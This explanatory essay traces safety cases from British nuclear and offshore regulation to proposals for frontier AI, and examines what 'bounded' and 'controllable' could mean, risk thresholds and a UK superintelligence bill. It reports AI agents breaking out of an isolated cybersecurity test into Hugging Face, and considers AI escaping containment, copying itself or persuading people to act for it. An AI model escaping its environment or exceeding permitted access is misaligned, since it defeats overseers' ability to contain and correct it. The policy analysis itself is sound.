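# Safety cases for AI systems: how a regulator would judge whether a system is bounded and controllable

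## What a safety case is and where the practice comes from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and someone else, often a regulator, examines it before the system may begin operating. British nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft all have safety cases. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the practice to the most capable AI models, and some proposals would forbid a company to release such a model without an adequate safety case.

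### The parts of a case

Suppose the owner of an office building wants to show that its passenger lift is safe enough to carry up to eight people between floors. This is the main claim, which the owner splits into smaller ones: the car will stop if a rope breaks, the doors will stay shut unless the car is level with a floor, and trapped passengers can call for help. Each claim needs evidence, such as the record of a brake test at full load or a drawing of the door lock. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, for instance why a brake test in March still counts in October. The operating context is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds: the lift carries only passengers, carries no more than eight at a time, and is serviced every month. If the owner lets a removal firm move furniture in the lift, the case doesn't cover that use.

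Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, name the parts slightly differently, as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and add two conditions. Readers should presume that the system is unsafe until the author convinces them otherwise, and the conclusion must be about an outcome, that the risk is acceptable. For example, proof that the installers followed every procedure does not by itself show that the lift is safe.

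Real cases can be long, so engineers often draw the skeleton as a diagram, in one of two notations. The safety firm Adelard developed Claims, Arguments and Evidence, or CAE. As Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* explains it, a claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false, an argument describes the approach to supporting it, and an evidence box refers to a report or record. Authors may leave the argument out where the step is obvious to the intended audience. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, came out of the University of York in the early 1990s and has more symbols. The current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains. The lift case would look like this in each:

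| Piece of the lift case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| "The lift is safe enough to carry up to eight passengers" | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| "Take each way a passenger could come to harm in turn" | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Report of the full-load brake test | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| Passengers only, monthly service | Text attached to the claim | Context (rounded box) |
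| "We have found every credible hazard" | No symbol of its own | Assumption (oval marked A) |

GSN forbids loops, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed. The standard also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not show that it is true. The weak spot in the lift diagram is the assumption in the oval. If the owner never thought of fire, passengers can still die even if every other box is correct. The diagram lets a reviewer see that assumption and challenge it.

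### From reactors to oil platforms

In 1957 one of the plutonium-producing reactors at Windscale caught fire. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires every plant to have a licence, and according to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), one of the standard licence conditions obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

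Other dangerous industries followed more slowly. Lord Robens's inquiry into safety at work concluded in 1972 that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso disaster in Italy came two years later. From 1984, British manufacturers who handled large amounts of dangerous substances had to write safety reports on their own sites. The offshore oil industry was still outside these arrangements on 6 July 1988, when escaping oil and gas exploded and burned on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, killing 167 men.

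Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The government accepted Cullen's conclusions in Parliament in November 1990. It said that the operator would keep the primary responsibility for safety and that the regulator would continuously review the case (Hansard, 1990). The resulting regulations took effect in May 1993. After a transitional period that ended in November 1995, it became an offence to run an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case.

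### Setting goals or writing rules

Cullen's reform moved the burden of proof to firms. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator writes detailed rules and inspectors check that firms obey them. Under goal-setting regulation, each firm has to show that its own design achieves a result set by the regulator. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule would require a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-setting rule would require that people do not fall over, without specifying how to prevent it.

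Penny and colleagues, who came from Britain's aviation regulator and from Adelard, criticised prescriptive safety regulation for three reasons. First, a firm that takes every required step has met its legal duty, so if those steps prove inadequate, the regulator who wrote them is at fault. Second, the rules are based on past experience, so they may suit a new technology poorly or even make it more dangerous. Third, the rules reflect best practice at the time of writing, so in a fast-moving field they can prevent firms from adopting the best methods known.

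A rule that requires a rail still has advantages, because anyone can understand it, an inspector can check it in a minute, and a small firm can follow it without hiring risk analysts. Wilkinson gives the example of British rules from 1965 for power presses. After someone had set a press's tools, nobody could use it until an appointed person had tested every safety device. Many people credited those rules, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone researched the causes in detail.

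In practice the two styles mix. An offshore operator writes into its safety case the permits, leak tests and isolation procedures it will use. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence if it works any other way. The operator has in effect written detailed rules for one platform. Wilkinson's reason for having the operator write them, rather than the regulator, is that the regulator cannot always be there and will never know the installation as well.

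The evidence that this works better is mixed. Wilkinson describes an operator that, while preparing a safety case, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. Another built separate living quarters at the end of a 70-metre bridge, a distance it chose by predicting the effects of a pipe failure on the main platform. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated the platforms, reported a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But the risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases, which the operators had written. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management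 systems; most of the others pointed to the Cullen report. Managers liked the idea of a safety case but disliked the paperwork.

A quarter of a century later, the people involved in the regime still supported it. In HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020), the vast majority of respondents, who were operators, workers' safety representatives and regulators, called the regime the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore.

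The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson called this claim bold in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Comparing industries cannot settle whether safety cases reduce accidents, since drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any rules. But even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits, and Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, compared the two styles of regulation without reaching a definitive conclusion. A bad safety case can also do harm by reassuring people, a problem Haddon-Cave (2017) called "paper safety" when describing the case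 for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. A regulator who applies safety cases to a new technology is therefore adopting a method that most practitioners trust, based more on experience than on measurement.

### Who writes, reviews and decides

In the British regimes, the operator writes the safety case and an independent regulator challenges it. The regulator can prohibit the activity if the case has serious gaps. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now regulates Britain's nuclear sites. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, assigns ownership of the case to the "dutyholder", the organisation with the legal duty to keep the site safe. A dutyholder may buy analysis from contractors, but it must understand the work well enough to act on it, and it remains legally responsible. The people who will use the case should help prepare it. ONR also expects an adequate case before a project moves to its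 next stage, for example from design to construction.

Even in the nuclear industry, which has the longest experience with safety cases, they tend to end up being written for the regulator. ONR issued the guide in 2026 to replace two older, more complicated ones. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the aim is to return safety cases to "practical, operational documents" that the dutyholder uses to run the site.

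Buhl and colleagues propose the same division of labour for AI. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer, ideally an independent one such as an outside auditor, examines it. The company's board or a regulator then makes the decision, and a regulator may also review the case.

AI companies already produce several safety documents that a reader could mistake for a safety case. A test report records what the testers tried and what happened. It may show that a model failed every hacking task in a set, which is useful evidence, but someone still has to argue that a model which fails those tasks cannot do serious damage by hacking. A model card, or the longer system card, describes a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses for outsiders. It may contain much of the material for a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues insist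 that a collection of relevant information becomes a safety case only when the author explains why the information is enough.

A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks across all its frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. It typically lists the dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards the company will add once a model reaches a given threshold. A safety case concerns one system. The company may base it on the framework by arguing that the model stays below every threshold, but must then also justify the thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough to release. A company can follow its framework fully without having such an explanation.

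### How the idea reached AI

Frontier models are general-purpose systems that can do many kinds of task, including some their developers did not plan for. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might describe one at the start of a safety case. Their example is a network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The developer first trains it on text from the web, using about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, then on people's judgements of its answers, to make it helpful, harmless and honest.

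In both stages, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs score well. The developer chooses the data and the scoring, but nobody specifies what the model should do in each situation and then builds it to match, as a lift-maker does with a door lock. Older safety cases depend on that match between specification and product. The aviation rules that Penny and colleagues describe, for example, require proof that every safety requirement for air-traffic software can be traced into the finished program, and that nothing else in the program undermines safety. Developers can't trace requirements into a trillion trained parameters in the same way, and they find out much of what a model can do by trying it.

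By early 2024, researchers and legislators were asking developers for proof of safety without specifying what would count as proof. One California bill called for a "positive safety determination". In March 2024, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, adapted the British practice to fill this gap. Their version is narrower than the industrial one because it covers only catastrophes. It sorts safety arguments into four families. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Buhl and colleagues later described how companies and regulators could use such cases, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities.

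Governments and companies quickly adopted the idea. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) made safety cases a research programme in 2024 and later published sample arguments, including one that a model cannot mount serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks. Two international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, took their definitions of a safety case from Clymer and colleagues and from Buhl and colleagues.

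Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, think that much was lost when safety cases were adapted for AI. Their main complaint is about timing. In nuclear power or aviation, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped, whereas most AI work treats the case as something to write when a finished model is ready for release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they stay in the air during tests. They also disagree with Clymer and colleagues, who want regulators to turn guidelines for safety cases into hard standards where they can, because such standards are more objective. Feakins and colleagues reply that this gives up the flexibility that was the reason for having safety cases.

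The criticism is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who chose to concentrate on deployment, but less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who allow for a case before a training run begins. A developer could object that most of the evidence about a trained model does not exist until training is over. Nuclear engineers face a milder form of this difficulty. ONR's guide allows a case at the early design stage to be largely a statement of intent, claims and principles, but requires the full arguments and evidence by the time the plant operates.

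## What "bounded" and "controllable" must mean before anyone can test them

In 2025 the campaign group ControlAI proposed that Britain turn its AI Security Institute into a regulator with the power to license AI models and shut them down. Its short brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require developers to get a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the amount in Buhl and colleagues' example. Four prohibitions would apply to models of every size. Three would ban building an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, letting an AI escape its designated environment, and using AI systems to improve other AI systems. The fourth, headed "No Unbounded AIs", would ban developing or deploying a system "for which a robust safety case cannot be made regarding capabilities of concern". Its purpose is to keep AI systems "predictable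 and controllable".

The prohibitions come from *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), the blogger starship006 thought the condition on unbounded AI was reasonable but objected to the one on AI that improves AI. The plan allowed AI to write "trivial functions" but not to play a "major role" in research, and programmers would disagree about which was which. The word "unbounded" is open to the same disagreement. The brief doesn't define "robust" or "capabilities of concern" either, and a board of the regulator would set the thresholds later.

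### One clause, three meanings

Under ControlAI's US version of the brief, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". Read literally, this permits only systems that no one can show to be safe. The wording is evidently a slip, because the same sentence in ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, reads "can be made". A court might correct such an obvious error.

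A subtler change would be harder to catch. In a version for use in any country, ControlAI describes safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". Under this definition, a system may have dangerous capabilities as long as its developer can argue that it won't use them. The heading about bounds suggests what Clymer and colleagues would call an argument from inability, but the definition also allows an argument that the system is trustworthy. Suppose a model could help design a pathogen but has refused every request from testers to do so. It might pass under this wording but would fail under a rule about capability.

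The clause on escape changes in the opposite direction. In the British brief, AI systems "must not escape" their environments, so an inspector could prove a breach only after an escape. In the general version they "must not be able to escape", which an inspector can test beforehand.

### Four limits that "bounded" could mean

"Bounded" could describe what a system is able to do, which actions its operators permit, how much it can change in the world, or how much its behaviour varies. For example, a town council might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices.

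A limit on ability is a limit on what the system can do even when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. The council's contractor might claim that the agent, with the best tools and prompts the testers can devise, completes fewer than 5% of a set of hacking tasks that each take a skilled person an hour. To be testable, the claim must specify the ability, the tasks, a numerical threshold and how much effort the testers will make. A small language model would pass easily. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues against building superintelligence, includes such models among the least problematic AI systems. Yet a small model's answers may change whenever a user rewords the question.

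A limit on permitted actions is a list of what the system may do. It might allow an agent to read an invoice, look up the matching order and queue a payment. Testers try to make the agent do anything else and count how often they succeed. This is the easiest limit to check because ordinary software outside the model can enforce it, but a short list of actions does not guarantee small effects. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* from If Anyone Builds It considers an AI that only talks. If it were persuasive enough, it could get people to take other actions for it.

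A limit on effects caps the damage a system can do, measured in pounds, injuries or disabled computers. The council's bank might refuse any payment the agent requests above £500, and any that would take the day's total above £20,000. The model inside the agent could still be expert at hacking, so the cap holds only if the model can't get past the bank's controls.

Testers could check a limit on variation by presenting the same invoice 1,000 times in different layouts and wordings and requiring the same decision at least 999 times. An auction program that always bids a pound more than its rival would pass a similar test every time, but against another program with the same rule and no spending limit, it would keep bidding until its owner was bankrupt.

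*Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post by Mateusz from early 2025, combines several of these limits. It allows a bounded system to have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints that prevent serious damage there. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It must be able to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at persuading people or know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before the assistant runs it.

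In the same post, an unbounded system is one for which nobody can justify an upper limit on ability low enough to rule out catastrophe. The definition depends on what people know about the system as well as what it can do, so a harmless model counts as unbounded if its developer cannot show that it is harmless. ControlAI's clause works in the same way.

Mateusz also separates the model from the whole system around it. Software that lets a model use tools can extend its abilities, and a monitor that blocks some of its outputs can reduce them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the AI Act makes a similar distinction, treating a model as a component and a system as a particular setup for using it. A developer who claims a limit therefore has to state whether it applies to the model or the system.

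### Four things people must be able to do

Whether a system is controllable depends partly on the people in charge of it. They need to watch, stop, correct and contain it, and success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another.

| Task | What a tester could measure | A system that passes | Where the same system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Share of harmful actions planted by testers that the monitor flags | A trading program that displays every order on a screen | Stopping: it places thousands of orders before anyone reacts |
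| Stop | Time from the order to halt until the system's last action | A medical chatbot that staff can switch off in seconds | Correcting: it recommends the same wrong dose after retraining |
| Correct | Share of new test cases in which a fault returns after a repair | A model that anyone can download and retrain | Containing: copies run on strangers' computers |
| Contain | Share of testers' attempts to reach outside systems that succeed | A model on a computer with no network connection and no logs | Watching: nobody can see what it has done |

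Watching and stopping also have to work quickly enough together. Mateusz describes the sequence: operators monitor the system, realise early enough that its effects will be bad, and then intervene. In symbols, they need

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(halt) < *t*(harm),

where *t*(harm) is the time the system takes to do unacceptable damage. Suppose the council's agent starts paying false invoices at a rate of 20 a minute. The monitor reports every five minutes, the supervisor takes ten minutes to decide, and the shutdown takes one. Up to 320 payments can go out in those 16 minutes, and at £500 each the council loses £160,000. With the bank's daily cap it loses at most £20,000 that day, even if the supervisor takes hours to act. A firm limit on effects can thus make up for slow control. Conversely, the larger the possible effects, or the less certain the limits, the more assurance Mateusz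 wants that people can interrupt the system.

Containment has already failed at OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in which the company had meant to keep them isolated. The evaluator METR reported the break-in that August.

### Why predictable and controllable are different

ControlAI's brief treats "predictable and controllable" as if one safety case would establish both. Haider goes further in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defining complete control to mean that people can predict all of an AI's actions and that the AI meets every safety requirement. Haider argues that nobody can achieve this for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, but a regulator rarely needs such complete control.

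Predictability and controllability are separate properties. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could not predict its moves, because anyone who could would have been able to play as well as it did. But they could switch it off at any time, and Keep the Future Human classes it as capable but narrow and very controllable. A program that pays out the same sum on the first of every month is perfectly predictable, but nobody can control it if the only person with the password has died.

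AlphaGo's programmers could confidently predict that it would only choose points on a board. A safety case needs this kind of prediction, that behaviour will stay within a stated range, more than it needs a forecast of each action. Such predictions become harder as systems become more capable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting the actions of an AI more intelligent than oneself is a more fundamental problem than giving it the right goals, and that the problem may have no solution. If they are right, developers could not predict such a system's effects well enough to justify a limit on them. The argument is much weaker for a less capable system in a closed environment.

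Yampolskiy (2020) points out in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has formally established that people can control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. This doesn't show that control is impossible, but under a rule that presumes a system unsafe, the developer has to supply evidence that it can be controlled.

### Other ways to word the test

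*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) treats the two properties separately. It asks developers to evaluate both dangerous capabilities and controllability, and to use the results to decide whether and how to release a model. This avoids a single pass mark, but it does not specify how bad a result has to be before the developer must stop.

The California bill of 2024 was more exact about ability. To make a "positive safety determination", a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for changes people might make to it after training. A developer who couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but had to take precautions, including the ability to shut it down completely. In effect, a developer could choose between showing a limit on the model's ability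 and accepting duties to control it. Legislators later dropped the determination, and the governor vetoed the bill.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025) treats loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is fairly precise about stopping and correcting a model. The Code requires companies to assess and reduce the risk, which is less demanding than proving in advance that a system is controllable.

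Another option is to limit computing power, because an inspector can count arithmetic operations more easily than abilities. Keep the Future Human starts from the view that nobody could control superintelligence and proposes worldwide limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. But the number of operations is only an indirect measure of capability, since a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number.

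### A bill that puts the burden on the minister

By the end of 2025 campaigners were asking the British government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, as in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). ControlAI then wrote a bill to do this, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026. The government will not back it but is exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bills from individual members very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out. The text is still useful as a detailed attempt to translate fears about uncontrollable AI into legal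 definitions.

The published draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage Britain's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't depend on intelligence, and a court can at least identify the institutions it names. That makes it firmer than the definition in ControlAI's earlier proposal, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, where superintelligence also had to be able to "upend international stability".

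Even so, nobody could test the new definition directly without letting a system try to defeat the state. The answer would also depend on the defenders, because the same model might qualify one year and not the next if the government had repaired its networks in between. The draft therefore relies on four "precursor skills" that would indicate that superintelligence is near:

- breaking into computer systems
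- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing or obtaining dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction of the important steps.

The list names specific skills, which ControlAI's earlier phrase "capabilities of concern" did not, but the draft sets no ceiling for any of them. A company commits an offence if it deliberately sets out to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills, meaning one that an expert in testing AI would consider a meaningful increase. A company could therefore commit a crime by improving a model's hacking from very poor to poor, while another could keep selling a model that already hacks at an expert level, as long as it left the model unchanged. The minister could restrict the stronger model only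 through separate emergency powers.

The Home Secretary would also prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, but would first have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". It would explain how the danger could arise, how each precaution reduces it, why the precautions are adequate together, and why they restrict no more than necessary. The Home Secretary would review it at least every six months. The assessment has the main parts of a safety case, but it covers a set of rules rather than a system, and a minister writes it, whereas Lord Cullen's reform after Piper Alpha moved the burden from the government to the operator.

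The second half of the draft, on enforcement and international agreements, contains no duty on developers to make a safety case either. Inspectors could test a system themselves and forbid the company to observe or keep the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. The minister could suspend work that seemed likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the minister could restrict the system for up to six months at a time. In each case the state has to find grounds for acting. (The section that sets fines for ignoring the precautions also refers to the wrong subsection, one that creates no offence.)

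A developer who wrote a safety case anyway would gain little from it. Compliance with a voluntary code is no defence against a charge of intentionally developing superintelligence. On a charge of recklessness, the court would consider extra precautions that the developer took to prevent superintelligence from emerging, but not precautions for managing it afterwards. The safety case could therefore help the developer with evidence that the system's ability was limited, but not with evidence that people could control the finished superintelligence.

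### Is the test a ban in disguise?

Critics of licensing argue that no general-purpose model could pass a test like ControlAI's. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a fast.ai essay, compares such models with computers and pens, because nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device will never help someone cause harm. It argues that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep people from using the model directly and offer them a narrow, closely controlled service instead, which leaves full access with whoever runs the service. The state of the science gives the critics some support. The International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* calls for a dedicated, well-funded research field to develop the missing science. If nobody yet knows how to make an adequate safety case for a frontier model, a law that requires one bans all frontier models until somebody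 works out how.

Defenders of the test reply that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, who knows the system best, profits from it and chose to build it. Manufacturers of bridges, electrical goods and children's toys already have to show that their products are safe. ControlAI openly wants a ban on the most powerful systems. It told the White House that no person, company or government should try to develop superintelligence, but it welcomed "tool" or "narrow" AI for work such as cancer research.

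The comparison with a pen is an argument only against requiring proof that a model can never contribute to any harm. Safety cases for other products don't require such proof. The owner of a lift has to show that particular dangers stay below a limit under stated conditions. By that standard, a small language model could meet a limit on hacking.

Frontier models are a harder case because customers pay for some of the same abilities that worry regulators. A model that can find security flaws can help people repair software or attack it. Mateusz calls a field high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage, and gives software for life-critical systems as an example. In such a field, a strict limit on ability would ban useful models along with dangerous ones.

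How much benefit people would give up this way depends on whether developers can build systems that are very strong in one field and weak in others. Mateusz conjectures that such systems could deliver the main benefits of superintelligence, and points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses no threat of catastrophe on its own. The post also cites general models that could answer doctoral-level questions in early 2025 but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. This is weaker evidence, because nobody had designed those gaps and developers couldn't be sure the next model would keep them. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone yet knows how to make an AI very good at reasoning in a narrow field without also making it good at reasoning in general.

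ControlAI's clause would ban today's frontier models if the "capabilities of concern" include abilities they already have and the safety case must show that those abilities are absent. If the developer could instead rely on limits to the system's effects and evidence that people can control it, the clause would be a demanding condition for a licence. The British brief allows either reading, so the regulator's board, rather than Parliament, would decide whether these models were banned in Britain.

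## Deciding how much risk is acceptable before the case is written

Before that board could judge any safety case, it would have to decide how much risk is too much. Suppose a developer concludes that releasing its new model adds a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity. Even if the reasoning is sound and the evidence excellent, a reviewer can't say whether the model is safe enough without an acceptance threshold. This is the level of risk, or of something that stands in for risk, above which the system may not go ahead. The threshold cannot be zero. Even Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, who calls for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that nobody can remove the risks entirely.

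*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the threshold should come before the estimate because a company that already has an estimate has a strong incentive to argue that this much risk is acceptable. Fixing the threshold in advance rules that argument out, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the developer in the example may revise its assumptions until its estimate falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 11,000. The reviewer therefore has to check how the company arrived at its figure.

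Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with their own thresholds, but consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them. In *Affirmative Safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set limits for certain risks and that developers show their activities keep those risks below the limits. The argument for giving regulators this role is that engineers can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide who should bear it, how to weigh possible deaths against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, or what to do when the estimates are poor.

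### The British figures

HSE worked out its answer for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended the method to all the risks it regulates. The general version is in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which dates from 2001 and which inspectors still use. It divides a person's yearly risk of death from an activity into three bands. For members of the public they are:

| Risk of death per year | Band | What the operator must do |
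|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Tolerable if ALARP | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Keep to good practice that is up to date |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the highest tolerable risk of death for workers at 1 in 1,000 per year. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose that number because it was close to the risk that people in dangerous jobs already ran.

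ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, summarises this as two questions for the operator: what more could you do to reduce the risk, and why haven't you done it? Cost is a good reason for not doing more only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a chemical works could fit a second shut-off valve that would prevent, on average, 0.1 deaths over the plant's lifetime. HSE then valued preventing one death at £1.65 million, so the valve's benefit is £165,000. If the risk is barely above the broadly acceptable band, the operator might refuse to pay much more than that. If the risk is close to the intolerable band, the operator might have to pay ten times as much, £1.65 million, since ten is the highest multiple anyone had suggested. According to the guidance,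 it was still unclear how the multiple should rise in between. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues say ALARP is vague, makes firms too cautious and holds back innovation.

HSE's inspectors first ask whether the operator follows established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* warns that good practice may not exist for some of the hazards that safety cases cover. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says the ALARP guidance is meant for unusual work of this kind and for work that could end in disaster. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, so a regulator would have to rely more than usual on each developer's own argument.

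The figures are harder to apply to AI. A limit on each person's risk works well for a factory with a few thousand neighbours, but an AI model could expose a whole country. If each of Britain's roughly 69 million people had a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, about 69 would die in an average year from something HSE would class as broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk also doesn't reflect whether people die separately or together, since a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone in Britain at once gives each person the same risk.

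For large accidents HSE therefore has a separate criterion, which it calls societal risk. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The withdrawn guidance extended this to other sizes of accident by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. In symbols, the limit on the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people is

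*F* = 1 / (100 × *N*).

This gives a frequency of once in 50,000 years for 500 deaths and once in 100 million years for a million deaths. HSE drew the line for chemical plants, and even there its policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. No developer could demonstrate a frequency of once in 100 million years for a technology that is a few years old.

### Probability, ability or added risk

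The most direct threshold for AI would also be a probability of some stated harm, as in other industries. American aviation guidance, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But aircraft engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a system. They propose that companies use a probability threshold to work out what level of ability is dangerous, then test whether a system has reached it.

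In a hypothetical example, a regulator might accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If ten groups a year try to mount one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 100,000. Experts judge how much laboratory help would do that, and testers use that as the limit. If safeguards stop nine of the ten groups from getting any help, the model can raise the tenth group's chance of success by ten times as much before the total risk passes the threshold. The method depends on knowing how many groups there are. If there are actually 100, the original limit is ten times too loose.

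Most companies base their risk thresholds on what a system can do rather than on the probability of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this the most common approach in their safety frameworks, and recommends that any threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. An ability is much easier to test than a risk. But according to Koessler and colleagues, companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it is to do so. That can make a threshold too strict, for instance when criminals have no access to the model or the likely victims have improved their defences.

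On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached "Critical", the most dangerous rating for hacking in the company's framework. Two days later, Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for ControlAI, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether models reached such levels. If the report is right, OpenAI kept the written threshold after disbanding the team that was supposed to apply it.

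The EU's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to set their criteria before they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues want. For each severe risk, a company must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add estimates of probability. It must justify where it sets the limit of acceptable risk, leave a margin for error, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Because each company chooses its own criteria, two companies could follow the Code properly and accept quite different amounts of risk.

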